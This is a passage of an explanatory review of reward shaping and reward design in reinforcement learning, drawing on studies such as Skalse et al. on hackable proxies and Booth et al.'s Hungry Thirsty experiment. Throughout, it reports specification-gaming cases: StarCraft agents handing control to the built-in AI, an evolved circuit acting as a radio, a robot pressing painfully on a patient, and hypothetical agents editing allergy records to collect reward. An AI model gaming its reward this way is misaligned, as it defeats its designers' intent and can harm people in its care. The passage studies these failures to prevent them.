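A designer could do the same with Lane's tree for giving a drug, raising the potential each time the agent completes the next operation in the plan. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from there. Every correct action then has a value of zero and every mistake has a negative value, so the agent can tell them apart without looking ahead. Experts' estimates of how far along a job is could serve as a rough version of this potential. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may explore in the wrong places and learn more slowly, but the optimal policy does not change.

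### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. For every bonus that is not a difference in potential, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. The same bonus might do no harm in many other environments, so the proof does not show that every such bonus causes gaming.

A designer can't tell from the reward function alone whether a bonus like the naive one in Klassen's example is safe. That bonus adds 3 points to each round trip, and the two moves subtract 1 point each, so the bicycle gains 1 point per trip. If each move subtracted 2 points, a round trip with the same bonus would earn 3 − 4 = −1 point, and the bicycle would do best to ride straight to the goal. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about the boat race, where a different arrangement of targets,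 or a course without a lagoon, would probably have kept the agent from circling.

When the environment is known, a designer can change the reward in more ways without changing what the agent should do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. For example, penalising an action that was already a mistake doesn't change which action is best. But the designer has to know which actions are mistakes, and designers often use shaping in tasks that nobody has solved yet.

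Awarding each bonus only once, as Chen and colleagues do, prevents loops, but the bonus can still change what the agent should do. Suppose the bicycle loses 4 points by visiting a side road off its line, and the designer puts a one-time bonus of 5 points at the end of that road. The best ride now includes the detour, which gains 1 point overall. If the designer gave the bonus as a potential instead, the bicycle would lose the 5 points again by the time it reached the goal, so the detour would still lose 4 points overall.

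A one-time bonus for a subgoal is harmless if the task can't be finished without reaching that subgoal, because every agent that finishes gets the bonus (discounting complicates this slightly, since an agent can gain by collecting the bonus early). In Lane's tree, any agent that really gives a dose must first fetch the drug. But it can skip checking the chart, so a bonus for checking could change which policy is optimal, which may be why a designer would want one.

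### Guidance or intent

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of any reward function it is added to, including a flawed one. If the optimal policy under the outcome reward exploits a loophole, that policy is still optimal after shaping, however carefully experts chose the subgoals used to define the potential.

Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about StarCraft II experiments in which the agents received no shaping reward. Their rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win battles. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. A potential that rose as the enemy lost health would not have fixed this, because leaving the area would have stayed just as rewarding. The researchers changed the environment so that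 the built-in AI could not step in. Penalising the agents for handing over control would also have worked, by changing the optimal policy.

A subgoal reward can therefore serve one of two purposes. It can guide the agent towards a policy that is already optimal under the rest of the reward function, in which case the safe way to write it is as a potential. Or it can express something the designer wants that the rest of the reward function leaves out. It then has to make a policy optimal that wasn't optimal before, so it can't be a potential, and the theorem doesn't protect against mistakes in it.

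If the drug-giving agent earns 10 points for each dose it gives and records, then when the patient is allergic to the drug, it earns 10 points for giving it anyway and 0 for calling the prescriber. A potential based on Lane's operations would not change that 10-point gap. The designer could reverse it by adding 15 points for calling the prescriber whenever the chart shows an allergy.

This reward conveys the designer's intent, but the designer has to check it for new loopholes. An agent that gives the drug and then calls the prescriber earns 25 points, so the designer has to withhold the 15 points if the agent has already given a dose. An agent that makes the call five times earns 75, so the designer has to award the points only once per patient. If the agent can edit the chart, it can add an allergy for every patient and earn 15 points each time instead of 10. Replacing the 15-point reward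 with a 20-point penalty for giving the drug to a patient with a recorded allergy avoids these three problems, but the agent could then gain by deleting the allergy from the chart first. Either way, the designer needs a record of allergies that the agent can't change.

Designers don't always notice when a reward they meant as guidance changes what the agent should do. In the Lego example, an agent flipped a red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues later clarified that the agent had received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the block if its bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. This reward was meant to guide the agent towards stacking, but it made flipping worthwhile in itself. If the designers had used the bonus as a potential, it would have cancelled out by the end of the episode, and the agent would have gained from flipping the block only if that helped it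 to stack.

Dharna and colleagues retell an older case in which the same thing happened to an evolutionary search, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the ones that score best. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted the search to produce a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second, and had deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. They scored each circuit on producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and keeping a steady rhythm. They meant the credit for any signal, even noise, only to give the search somewhere to start, but it stayed in the score throughout. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. It amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to look steady during each 2-millisecond test.

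It would help to write the two kinds of reward separately. The designer would first combine the outcome reward with the bonuses and penalties needed to express intent, and check that the best policy under this combined reward is one they would accept. They would then add the remaining subgoals as a potential, which, by the theorem, doesn't change which policies are best. A task analysis can supply both kinds, since the conditions in its plans mostly express intent ("if the patient is allergic, call the prescriber") and its breakdown of routine work mostly offers guidance.

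The division is less clear in practice, because the theorem concerns optimal policies and real agents often learn suboptimal ones. In Osei's grid, hiding all the dirt under the rug scored only 0.1 more on the sensor than delivering it to the bin. When two policies score that closely, the agent's choice may depend on which one it finds first. A potential that drew the agent towards the bin might therefore lead it to deliver the dirt, even though the optimal policy would still be to hide it. This would be useful, but a more thorough learner could still discover later that hiding the dirt scores higher.

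### Leaving out some of the rooms

Even a designer who tries to express intent will leave something out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise an incomplete reward function as a proxy for the true one. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

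Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, at 1 point each. The designer could reward the robot for only some of the rooms:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

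The proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Roughly, a designer can leave out subtasks if together they matter no more than any single rewarded subtask.

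A proxy can be unhackable even if the best policy for the proxy isn't the best for the owner. For example, the robot can earn the full 2 points from the proxy and leave the kitchen dirty forever. The definition only rules out changes in policy that increase the proxy reward but make things worse for the owner.

The weights on the subtasks also matter. Suppose the designer rewards all three rooms equally, but the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. That proxy is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone (2 points against 1), while the owner would prefer the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5). An expert who lists every subtask but misjudges the value of one can therefore leave a loophole, just as an expert who omits a subtask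 can.

These results assume that the robot follows a fixed rule with no randomness. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with certain probabilities, and far fewer proxies are safe in that setting. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen, for example, is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on a random nine days out of ten earns an average of 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

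The loophole arises because the proxy gives the same score to cleaning the attic as to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter. If the better policy is made slightly unreliable, it earns slightly less proxy reward, so the worse policy scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, some disagreement like this exists unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and gives every policy the same score. Adding a potential to the true reward or multiplying it by a positive number preserves the ranking, but leaving out a subtask that the designer cares about changes it.

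The theorem still holds if we exclude bad policies, which a well-trained agent won't use, or very random ones. Skalse and colleagues show that it applies even when the agent considers only policies that come within a small margin of the best proxy reward, or only policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies, such as all the policies without randomness, does help, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a meaningful way. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy, though, and the attic-only proxy shows that an obvious simplification may not qualify. The theorem also doesn't cover language models and many other modern agents, because they choose their actions at random with learned probabilities.

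Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it disagrees with the true reward at all, even in ways no agent would ever encounter. For example, they say a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. The definition also treats a tiny loss of true reward like a catastrophic one. They suggest that future work could ignore small losses or weight disagreements by how likely training is to reach them.

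The theorem also gives no reason to prefer an outcome reward to subgoal rewards. A reward for a clear floor at the end of the hour is still a proxy, and it fails the same test if the owner cares about anything else, such as where the toys went. The theorem doesn't measure how much harm a proxy can do, either. Adding the forgotten kitchen to an attic-and-bedroom reward, with the right weight, removes the disagreement completely. But if twenty subtasks were forgotten, adding only one of them leaves the proxy hackable in the strict sense, even if the remaining disagreements are rare or trivial.

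Only experiments can show how often hackable proxies lead to gaming. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies for several environments and found that training on them led to gaming in five of nine settings. In some such experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who tests subgoal rewards on a weak or half-trained agent could therefore see good results and wrongly conclude that the rewards are sound.

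Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies the agent can use, limiting how hard training optimises the proxy, or relying less on reward altogether. The expert's task structure could help with the first. If the drug cabinet stays locked until the agent opens the patient's chart, the agent can't fetch the drug first, whatever the reward for opening the chart. The agent could still open the chart and ignore the allergy, so the designer would have to address that separately.

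## Do people write sound subgoal rewards?

A task analysis lists subgoals and the conditions for pursuing them. Before an agent can learn from the list, someone has to decide how many points each subgoal is worth. Experiments suggest that people can often name useful subgoals but are much worse at setting the point values.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls blocking some routes. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can only eat if it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking at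 the water cures this. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking is a subgoal because it scores nothing itself, but the agent has to do it when thirsty before it can eat.

Participants wrote the reward function as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The agent receives the matching number at every step. Three examples are:

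| Agent's state | True score | Participant P25 | Singh, Lewis and Barto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The true score is an outcome reward, and every available learning algorithm could learn the task from it. The function in the last column comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto, who searched in 2009 for the one that worked best in a version of the task without a time limit.

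The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. They had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they thought aloud as they worked. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a grid of 16.

Booth and colleagues checked each submission by computing the best policy for the participant's reward function and scoring that policy on the true objective. They called the reward function valid if this score matched that of the best policy for the true objective. This tests the reward function itself, regardless of how well any agent learned from it.

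All but one of the participants (97%) added rewards or penalties to the true objective, although they didn't need to. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The outcome reward was valid in every layout, so the participants introduced all of these faults.

### Why the agent keeps drinking

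P25 ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by being only hungry, only thirsty, and both. P25's four rewards follow this ranking, but an agent gets the most reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as it is in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and the agent has just had a drink. It has a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. If it does, the round trip earns on average:

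- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- Ten meals, the last of which leaves it thirsty: 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1.0 = −9
- One drink: 0.3

The total is 2.65 points over 29 steps. An agent that stayed at the water and drank for 29 steps would earn 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. (If thirst can return in the same step as a drink, it would earn about 4.9, which is still more.)

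On the other 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty after about four steps on average, has to turn back, and loses about 4 points. The average trip across both cases loses about 1.4 points, while drinking for the same length of time earns about 5. By the true score, however, the average trip is worth about four steps without hunger, and drinking forever is worth none.

Distance matters because each extra step between the food and the water adds a step at −1 to the journey back. If the food is only three steps away, the two policies earn nearly the same under P25's numbers. Another participant, P23, submitted rewards of [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], in the same order as the table. These were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, so a designer who tested only that layout would have missed that, in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry and not thirsty.

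The agent gets stuck partway to its goal, as in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example. Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward function avoids this. It gives a slightly higher reward for being hungry but not thirsty than for being hungry and thirsty, so the agent has a reason to drink, but it still loses 0.01 points for every step it waits at the water.

The four-number format made this mistake easy. It rewards the agent for being in a state, so participants could not write a one-time bonus for drinking, or a potential, which would reward the agent for quenching its thirst and take the reward back when the thirst returned. Booth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might write better rewards with more structure, such as a reward machine.

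### Reward as praise

Booth and colleagues' analysis of what participants said found that 83% reasoned as P25 did, by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. One of them, P23, observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but still gave that state 0.5 points in the final reward function.

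People without this training make the same mistake. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants watched one move at a time and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that followed the path towards the house and cut back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39, so a dog that maximised reward would have gone round the loop forever, like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. When another 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 still gave a positive total for the loop on the last day.

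Ho and colleagues suggest this happens because people use rewards to tell a learner that an action was correct. This works if the learner understands rewards that way, as a child might, but a reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Only one of the 39 people gave rewards in a pattern suited to such an agent.

Booth and colleagues' participants knew how the algorithm used their numbers, and more than half still wrote a reward function that failed in at least one layout. But they were experts in the algorithm rather than in a line of work such as nursing, and the study covers one small artificial task. The task's outcome reward also captured everything that was intended, so adding subgoals could not fill any gaps. In a real job, the outcome reward would be incomplete, so subgoals might be worth using despite the risk of the same mistakes.

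### Trial and error

Designers usually look for such mistakes by training an agent and watching what it does. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The results can be misleading, because they also depend on the learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. For example, one reward function that participant P20 tried led to a total true score of about 138,000 over 5,000 practice runs with one algorithm, while the one P20 submitted led to about 1,000.

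Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions with a single algorithm, changing only how heavily it discounted later rewards. The rankings of the reward functions at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

Reading a reward function's numbers isn't a reliable way to check it either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task and asked which would better satisfy a domain expert. The practitioners could watch 12 recorded runs and see how the expert ranked them. Their choice trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

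They chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how closely each reward function's ranking of the runs matched the expert's. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, suppose a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so this reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six comparisons, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

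The study used the task's true score in place of an expert, so the result shows how useful an accurate ranking is, but not whether real experts can supply one. It also suggests that people do better if a computer adds up the rewards for them.

### Subgoals from untrained people

Two studies by Takato Okudo and Seiji Yamada asked people only to name subgoals. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), ten people, half of them computer science students, each chose two subgoals for crossing a grid of four rooms joined by doorways and two for steering a ball around obstacles in a pinball game. Another five people, all amateurs in computer science, wrote how they would teach a robot arm to pick up a box and move it, as if they were teaching their own child. All five gave the same two subgoals, first reaching a position where the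 arm could grasp the box and then grasping it.

The researchers turned each person's subgoals into a potential that rose by a fixed amount when the agent reached the next subgoal. In *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), they again used subgoals from ten and five people, but the program learned how much each stage was worth. Both studies compared people's subgoals with random subgoals, no subgoals, and a simpler potential that was high only while the agent was at a subgoal.

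The table shows the average number of practice runs, or batches of runs for the arm, that the agents needed to reach a set standard. The standard was 50 steps per run in the four rooms, 1,000 in pinball and a 60% success rate with the arm.

| Task and how the amounts were set | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | Simpler potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four rooms, fixed | 36 | 38 | 54 | 376 |
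| Four rooms, learned | 33 | 36 | 52 | 60 |
| Pinball, fixed | 64 | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Pinball, learned | 57 | 89 | 101 | 93 |
| Robot arm, fixed | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

Agents learned fastest with people's subgoals in every row, but some of the differences could be due to chance. With fixed reward amounts, the advantage over no subgoals was statistically significant in pinball but not in the four rooms or with the arm. With learned amounts, it was significant in both navigation tasks.

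Random subgoals did nearly as well in the four rooms because about 65% of them happened to lie on a best route to the goal. In pinball about 20% did, and in the robot arm task none did. People's knowledge therefore seems to matter most in tasks where few states are useful subgoals, which probably include most real jobs.

The simpler potential did badly, although it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal gains points when it enters a doorway and loses them when it leaves, so it has little reason to go on to the next room. It keeps the points under the potential that counts subgoals. Both potentials used the same doorways, which people had chosen, and differed only in how the researchers turned them into rewards.

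The participants did not have to decide how much reward a subgoal earned. In the fixed-amount study, Okudo and Yamada tried a range of values and settled on 0.01 for the four rooms and 100 for pinball, each a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. They found that the method was very sensitive to this value, and that setting it to 1 in the four rooms, the same as the goal reward, could make learning worse.

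The two studies show only that untrained people can tell an agent where to go next. Neither study measured specification gaming, and adding subgoals as potentials could not have removed a loophole from the outcome reward.

### How large a subgoal reward should be

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied how the size of rewards affects learning. They took a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, decided what the agent should do in each square, and generated about 10 million reward functions by giving every square a random reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of these, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal. People don't choose rewards at random, but the result gives an idea of how rare such reward functions are. Among the 5,000, some led to much faster learning than others.

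Sowerby and colleagues tested subgoals in a corridor of 60 squares, with the goal at the far end and a subgoal every three squares. The goal was worth 1 point and every ordinary square −1. They note that it is hard to tell which value will work for the obvious design, in which all subgoals are worth the same. They found that −0.7, slightly better than an ordinary square, kept the intended policy optimal.

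That value leaves very little room for error. The agent can head for the goal, passing a subgoal every third step, or shuttle between a subgoal and an adjacent square, landing on the subgoal every second step. The paper uses a discount factor of 0.95, so from the first subgoal the 1 point at the far end is worth about 0.06. With subgoals at −0.7, heading for the goal beats shuttling by at most 0.1 points. With subgoals at −0.6, shuttling is worth about −15.9 in total and heading for the goal about −16.2, so the optimal policy is to shuttle at the first subgoal forever.

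Even at −0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. It learned much faster when Sowerby and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the amounts. The program made later subgoals worth more than earlier ones, so the agent could always earn more by moving on. When the program could set a separate reward for every square, it made all the rewards before the goal negative, so that stopping early was never better than finishing.

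An expert who knows the order of the subgoals could follow both rules by making the rewards rise towards the goal and keeping them negative until the agent reaches it. But negative rewards encourage an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. An agent that administers drugs and loses points at every step would gain by skipping a check, or by any failure that ended the episode early, unless the designer penalised these more heavily.

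The optimisation program also needed the correct policy as an input, which a designer doesn't have for an unsolved task. Sowerby and colleagues tested the rewards it produced in small environments, mostly with one simple learning algorithm.

### Dividing the work

These results suggest that people should name the subgoals and leave the amounts to a computer. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes such a method, in which a domain expert supplies a set of important states and an optimisation program decides how much reward to attach to each. The program searches for the amounts that make learning easiest, but only among reward functions whose optimal policies are also optimal under the original reward. This rules out P25's mistake, since drinking forever is not optimal under the true score. Like Sowerby and colleagues' program, it needs the optimal policies or a good estimate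 of them.

The method suits subgoals that are only meant to guide the agent. It can't set the reward for calling the prescriber when a patient is allergic to a drug, because that reward has to change the optimal policy. Someone who understands the work has to judge how bad it is to give the drug anyway, compared with missing a dose or interrupting a doctor. Shi and Knox propose having that person compare examples of behaviour, then using an algorithm to find weights that fit the answers.

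*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a reward function that a person has already written. Its method trains an agent on that function, asks people to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and lowers the reward wherever it was wrongly high. In Hungry Thirsty, someone who saw one agent drinking for 200 steps and another fetching food could easily say which was better, without knowing that the 0.3 was at fault. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for a related approach, inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants.

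Language models can now set the amounts too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this, including *RDA*. In these systems, the model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and revises the function based on the results, mostly by adjusting its weights. Agents trained on the resulting rewards typically score far higher than agents trained on rewards written by people.

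However, the scores themselves can be poor proxies for good behavior. When the systems trained simulated humanoid robots to walk and crawl, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple policies by hand and found that a robot could earn about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

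## Can a hierarchy of subgoals express intent that a single reward cannot?

Changing the amounts in a reward function only helps if the function's inputs include what matters. Suppose an agent reads a patient's chart and puts it back, leaving the ward just as it was. A reward function that depends only on the current state of the ward and the agent's next action gives the same reward for giving a drug whether or not the agent has read the chart.

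*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) added the agent's current and previous subtasks as inputs to the reward function. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that breaking a task into subtasks can convey more of a designer's intent.

### Two levels of reward

An agent in this scheme has two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and a low-level policy chooses individual actions until the subtask ends. Each policy has its own reward function:

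- The *high-level reward*, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the current state s, and the subtask o that the agent is about to start. It expresses which subtask should come next.
- The *low-level reward*, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the current subtask and the agent's next action a. It expresses how the agent should carry out the subtask.

Qian and colleagues compare these with a *flat* reward, r(s, a), which depends only on the state and the action.

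In one of their tasks, an agent moves two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink, and the designer wants it to alternate between apples and eggs whenever it can. Suppose one apple and one egg are already in the sink. The agent should fetch an apple next if the egg went in last, and an egg if the apple did. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so a flat reward has to give the same number of points for picking up an apple in either case. A high-level reward can give a bonus only when the previous subgoal, o⁻, is "place an egg" and the next subgoal, o, is "pick up an apple", or when o⁻ is "place an apple" and o is "pick up an egg".

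The designer also wants the agent to stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool when dealing with an egg, but doesn't mind if it passes the stool on the way to an apple. An agent walking to the table empty-handed may be in the same place and take the same step whichever item it is going to fetch, so a flat reward must penalise both trips or neither. A low-level reward can penalise just the trip for the egg.

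These two examples follow the paper's proofs that some intentions fit a hierarchical reward but not a flat one. Any intention that fits a flat reward also fits a hierarchical one, because a hierarchical reward doesn't have to use its extra inputs.

### Results in three simulated tasks

Qian and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations:

- *Rescue World.* A robot on a grid delivers four supplies. It should deliver everything of one type before switching to the other, and avoid danger zones while it is carrying something.
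- *iTHOR.* This is the task with the apples, the eggs and the stool.
- *Kitchen.* An agent makes a salad and should chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. The simulation supplies the low-level policies, so only the high-level reward matters.

They described these rules in plain English to the language model GPT-4o, which wrote 24 hierarchical and 24 flat reward functions for each task. During training, they added each one to the task's own reward, which in Rescue World gave the robot 30 points per delivery and subtracted 1 per step. All the agents had the same two-level structure, so only the rewards differed. They also trained agents on the task's own reward alone, and on flat and hierarchical rewards they wrote by hand.

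The table shows the percentage of policies that earned the highest possible score for following the rules.

| Reward added to the task's own | Rescue World | iTHOR | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat, written by GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Hierarchical, written by GPT-4o | 69% | 62.5% | 93% |
| Flat, written by hand | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hierarchical, written by hand | 80% | 100% | 100% |

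The researchers then recruited 40 people online to watch videos of the agents and rate how well they followed the rules, from 1 to 5. Thirty people passed the attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. The raters didn't know which reward produced which agent. In Rescue World, they gave agents with hierarchical rewards an average of 4.64 overall and agents with flat rewards 3.46. The difference came mostly from the delivery order (4.76 against 2.42), and the ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar. In Kitchen, the average for chopping order was 4.47 with hierarchical rewards and 1.70 with flat rewards.

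The figures for GPT-4o's rewards exclude every reward function that failed to run or whose agent didn't complete the task. For hierarchical rewards, this filter removed nearly half of the original 24 in each task, so the percentages correspond to 9 of 13 policies in Rescue World and 13 of 14 in Kitchen. Without the filter, a designer using this method would get a good agent only 38% of the time in Rescue World and 54% in Kitchen. Hierarchical rewards still did better than flat rewards, which produced at most 3 successes out of 24 in Rescue World and 1 in Kitchen.

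### Memory or hierarchy?

In Kitchen, the state already shows which ingredients the agent has chopped, so a flat reward can express the order. The hand-written flat reward did this perfectly, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards did. To recognise that the agent was chopping an onion, the flat code had to compare the positions of the agent, the chopping board and the onion, whereas the hierarchical code could refer to a subtask called "Chop Onion". The gap between 10% and 93% therefore shows that hierarchical rewards were easier for GPT-4o to write, not that they could express more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably close much of this gap.

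In the other two tasks, the rules about order depend on earlier events. The prompts told GPT-4o not to store information between steps, and it often responded by using variables that didn't exist. One of its flat rewards for Rescue World had a variable for the last item delivered, but fixed it at −1, so the agent could never earn the bonus that depended on it.

Including the last delivered item in the state would solve this problem without a hierarchy. Qian and colleagues didn't test a flat reward with that information, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy and how much from remembering the last item.

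A clever designer could probably have managed without the memory too, because the tasks are small. In the paper's printed map, Rescue World has two supplies of each type. After the first delivery, fewer supplies remain of the type the robot started on, so a flat bonus for picking up the scarcer type would enforce the rule. In iTHOR, a flat reward could require the order apple, egg, apple, egg. This is stricter than the designer's rule, which also allows the agent to start with an egg, but an agent that followed it would earn full marks. Memory matters more in jobs like giving drugs, where an earlier step may leave no trace.

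### Reward machines

A reward machine, the small diagram of stages from Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task, also supplies memory. They define it by a set of internal states, a starting state, any final states, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for the reward in each state. A separate *labelling function* marks events in the environment with labels such as "the agent has delivered an egg", and the machine changes state according to those labels.

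A machine with three states can express the rule about apples and eggs:

| Machine's state | Agent delivers an apple | Agent delivers an egg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered yet | 0 points, go to "apple last" | 0 points, go to "egg last" |
| Apple last | 0 points, stay | 5 points, go to "egg last" |
| Egg last | 5 points, go to "apple last" | 0 points, stay |

An agent that alternates earns 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points, which is also the maximum for this rule in Qian and colleagues' scoring. One that delivers both apples and then both eggs earns 5. The agent can't tell which item will earn the bonus unless it observes the machine's state as well as the kitchen. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that including the machine's state in what the agent observes makes the reward an ordinary one that standard learning algorithms can handle.

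Reward machines can keep track of more history than Qian and colleagues' high-level reward, which takes only one previous subtask as input. For instance, a machine could require an agent to check the chart before giving the drug, however many other subtasks came in between. Its memory is still finite, so it can count up to any fixed number, with one state per count, but it can't count without limit.

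However, a reward machine responds to events, and no event has yet occurred when an agent sets off to fetch an egg. The rule about the stool therefore needs the current subtask as an input. The hand-written flat reward in iTHOR avoided this need by always keeping the agent away from the stool, which satisfied the rule but restricted the agent more than the designer wanted.

Using the agent's chosen subtask as an input also creates a possible loophole. An agent could select "pick up an apple", walk past the stool without a penalty, and then pick up an egg instead. The iTHOR simulation discourages this with a 5-point penalty for picking up the wrong type of item. In a real job, the designer would have to check that the agent was doing the subtask it had selected.

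Qian and colleagues argue that reward machines serve a different purpose, speeding up learning, and that it isn't clear how easily people can specify them. Language models can now do some of the specifying. *ARM-FM* (2025) turns a written task description into a reward machine that also rewards subgoals such as collecting keys and opening doors. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes a stricter one that gives a single point once the agent has reached a red triangle, a green object and a blue object in that order. Both machines can represent the order of the subgoals, but the second doesn't reward the subgoals themselves.

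### Recognising when a subgoal is complete

A reward machine is only as reliable as its labelling function. In a simulation, the designer can usually write this function as code that reads the positions of objects directly, but on a robot in a real kitchen, the function has to infer them from camera images alone.

*RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to label what the agent sees. Suppose the model labels a closed drawer as open in 1 image out of 100, and an episode has 200 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label in an episode where the drawer stays closed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A machine that acted on every label would usually reward the agent for opening the drawer even though it never did.

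*RM-VLM* therefore keeps a probability for each of the machine's states and updates it using the vision model's known error rates. It also uses facts about the environment. For example, if the agent has to unlock a drawer before opening it, a single false report that the drawer is open can't mark the task complete. In a grid world, a robot manipulation task and a 3D collection task, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained on other rewards from vision-language models.

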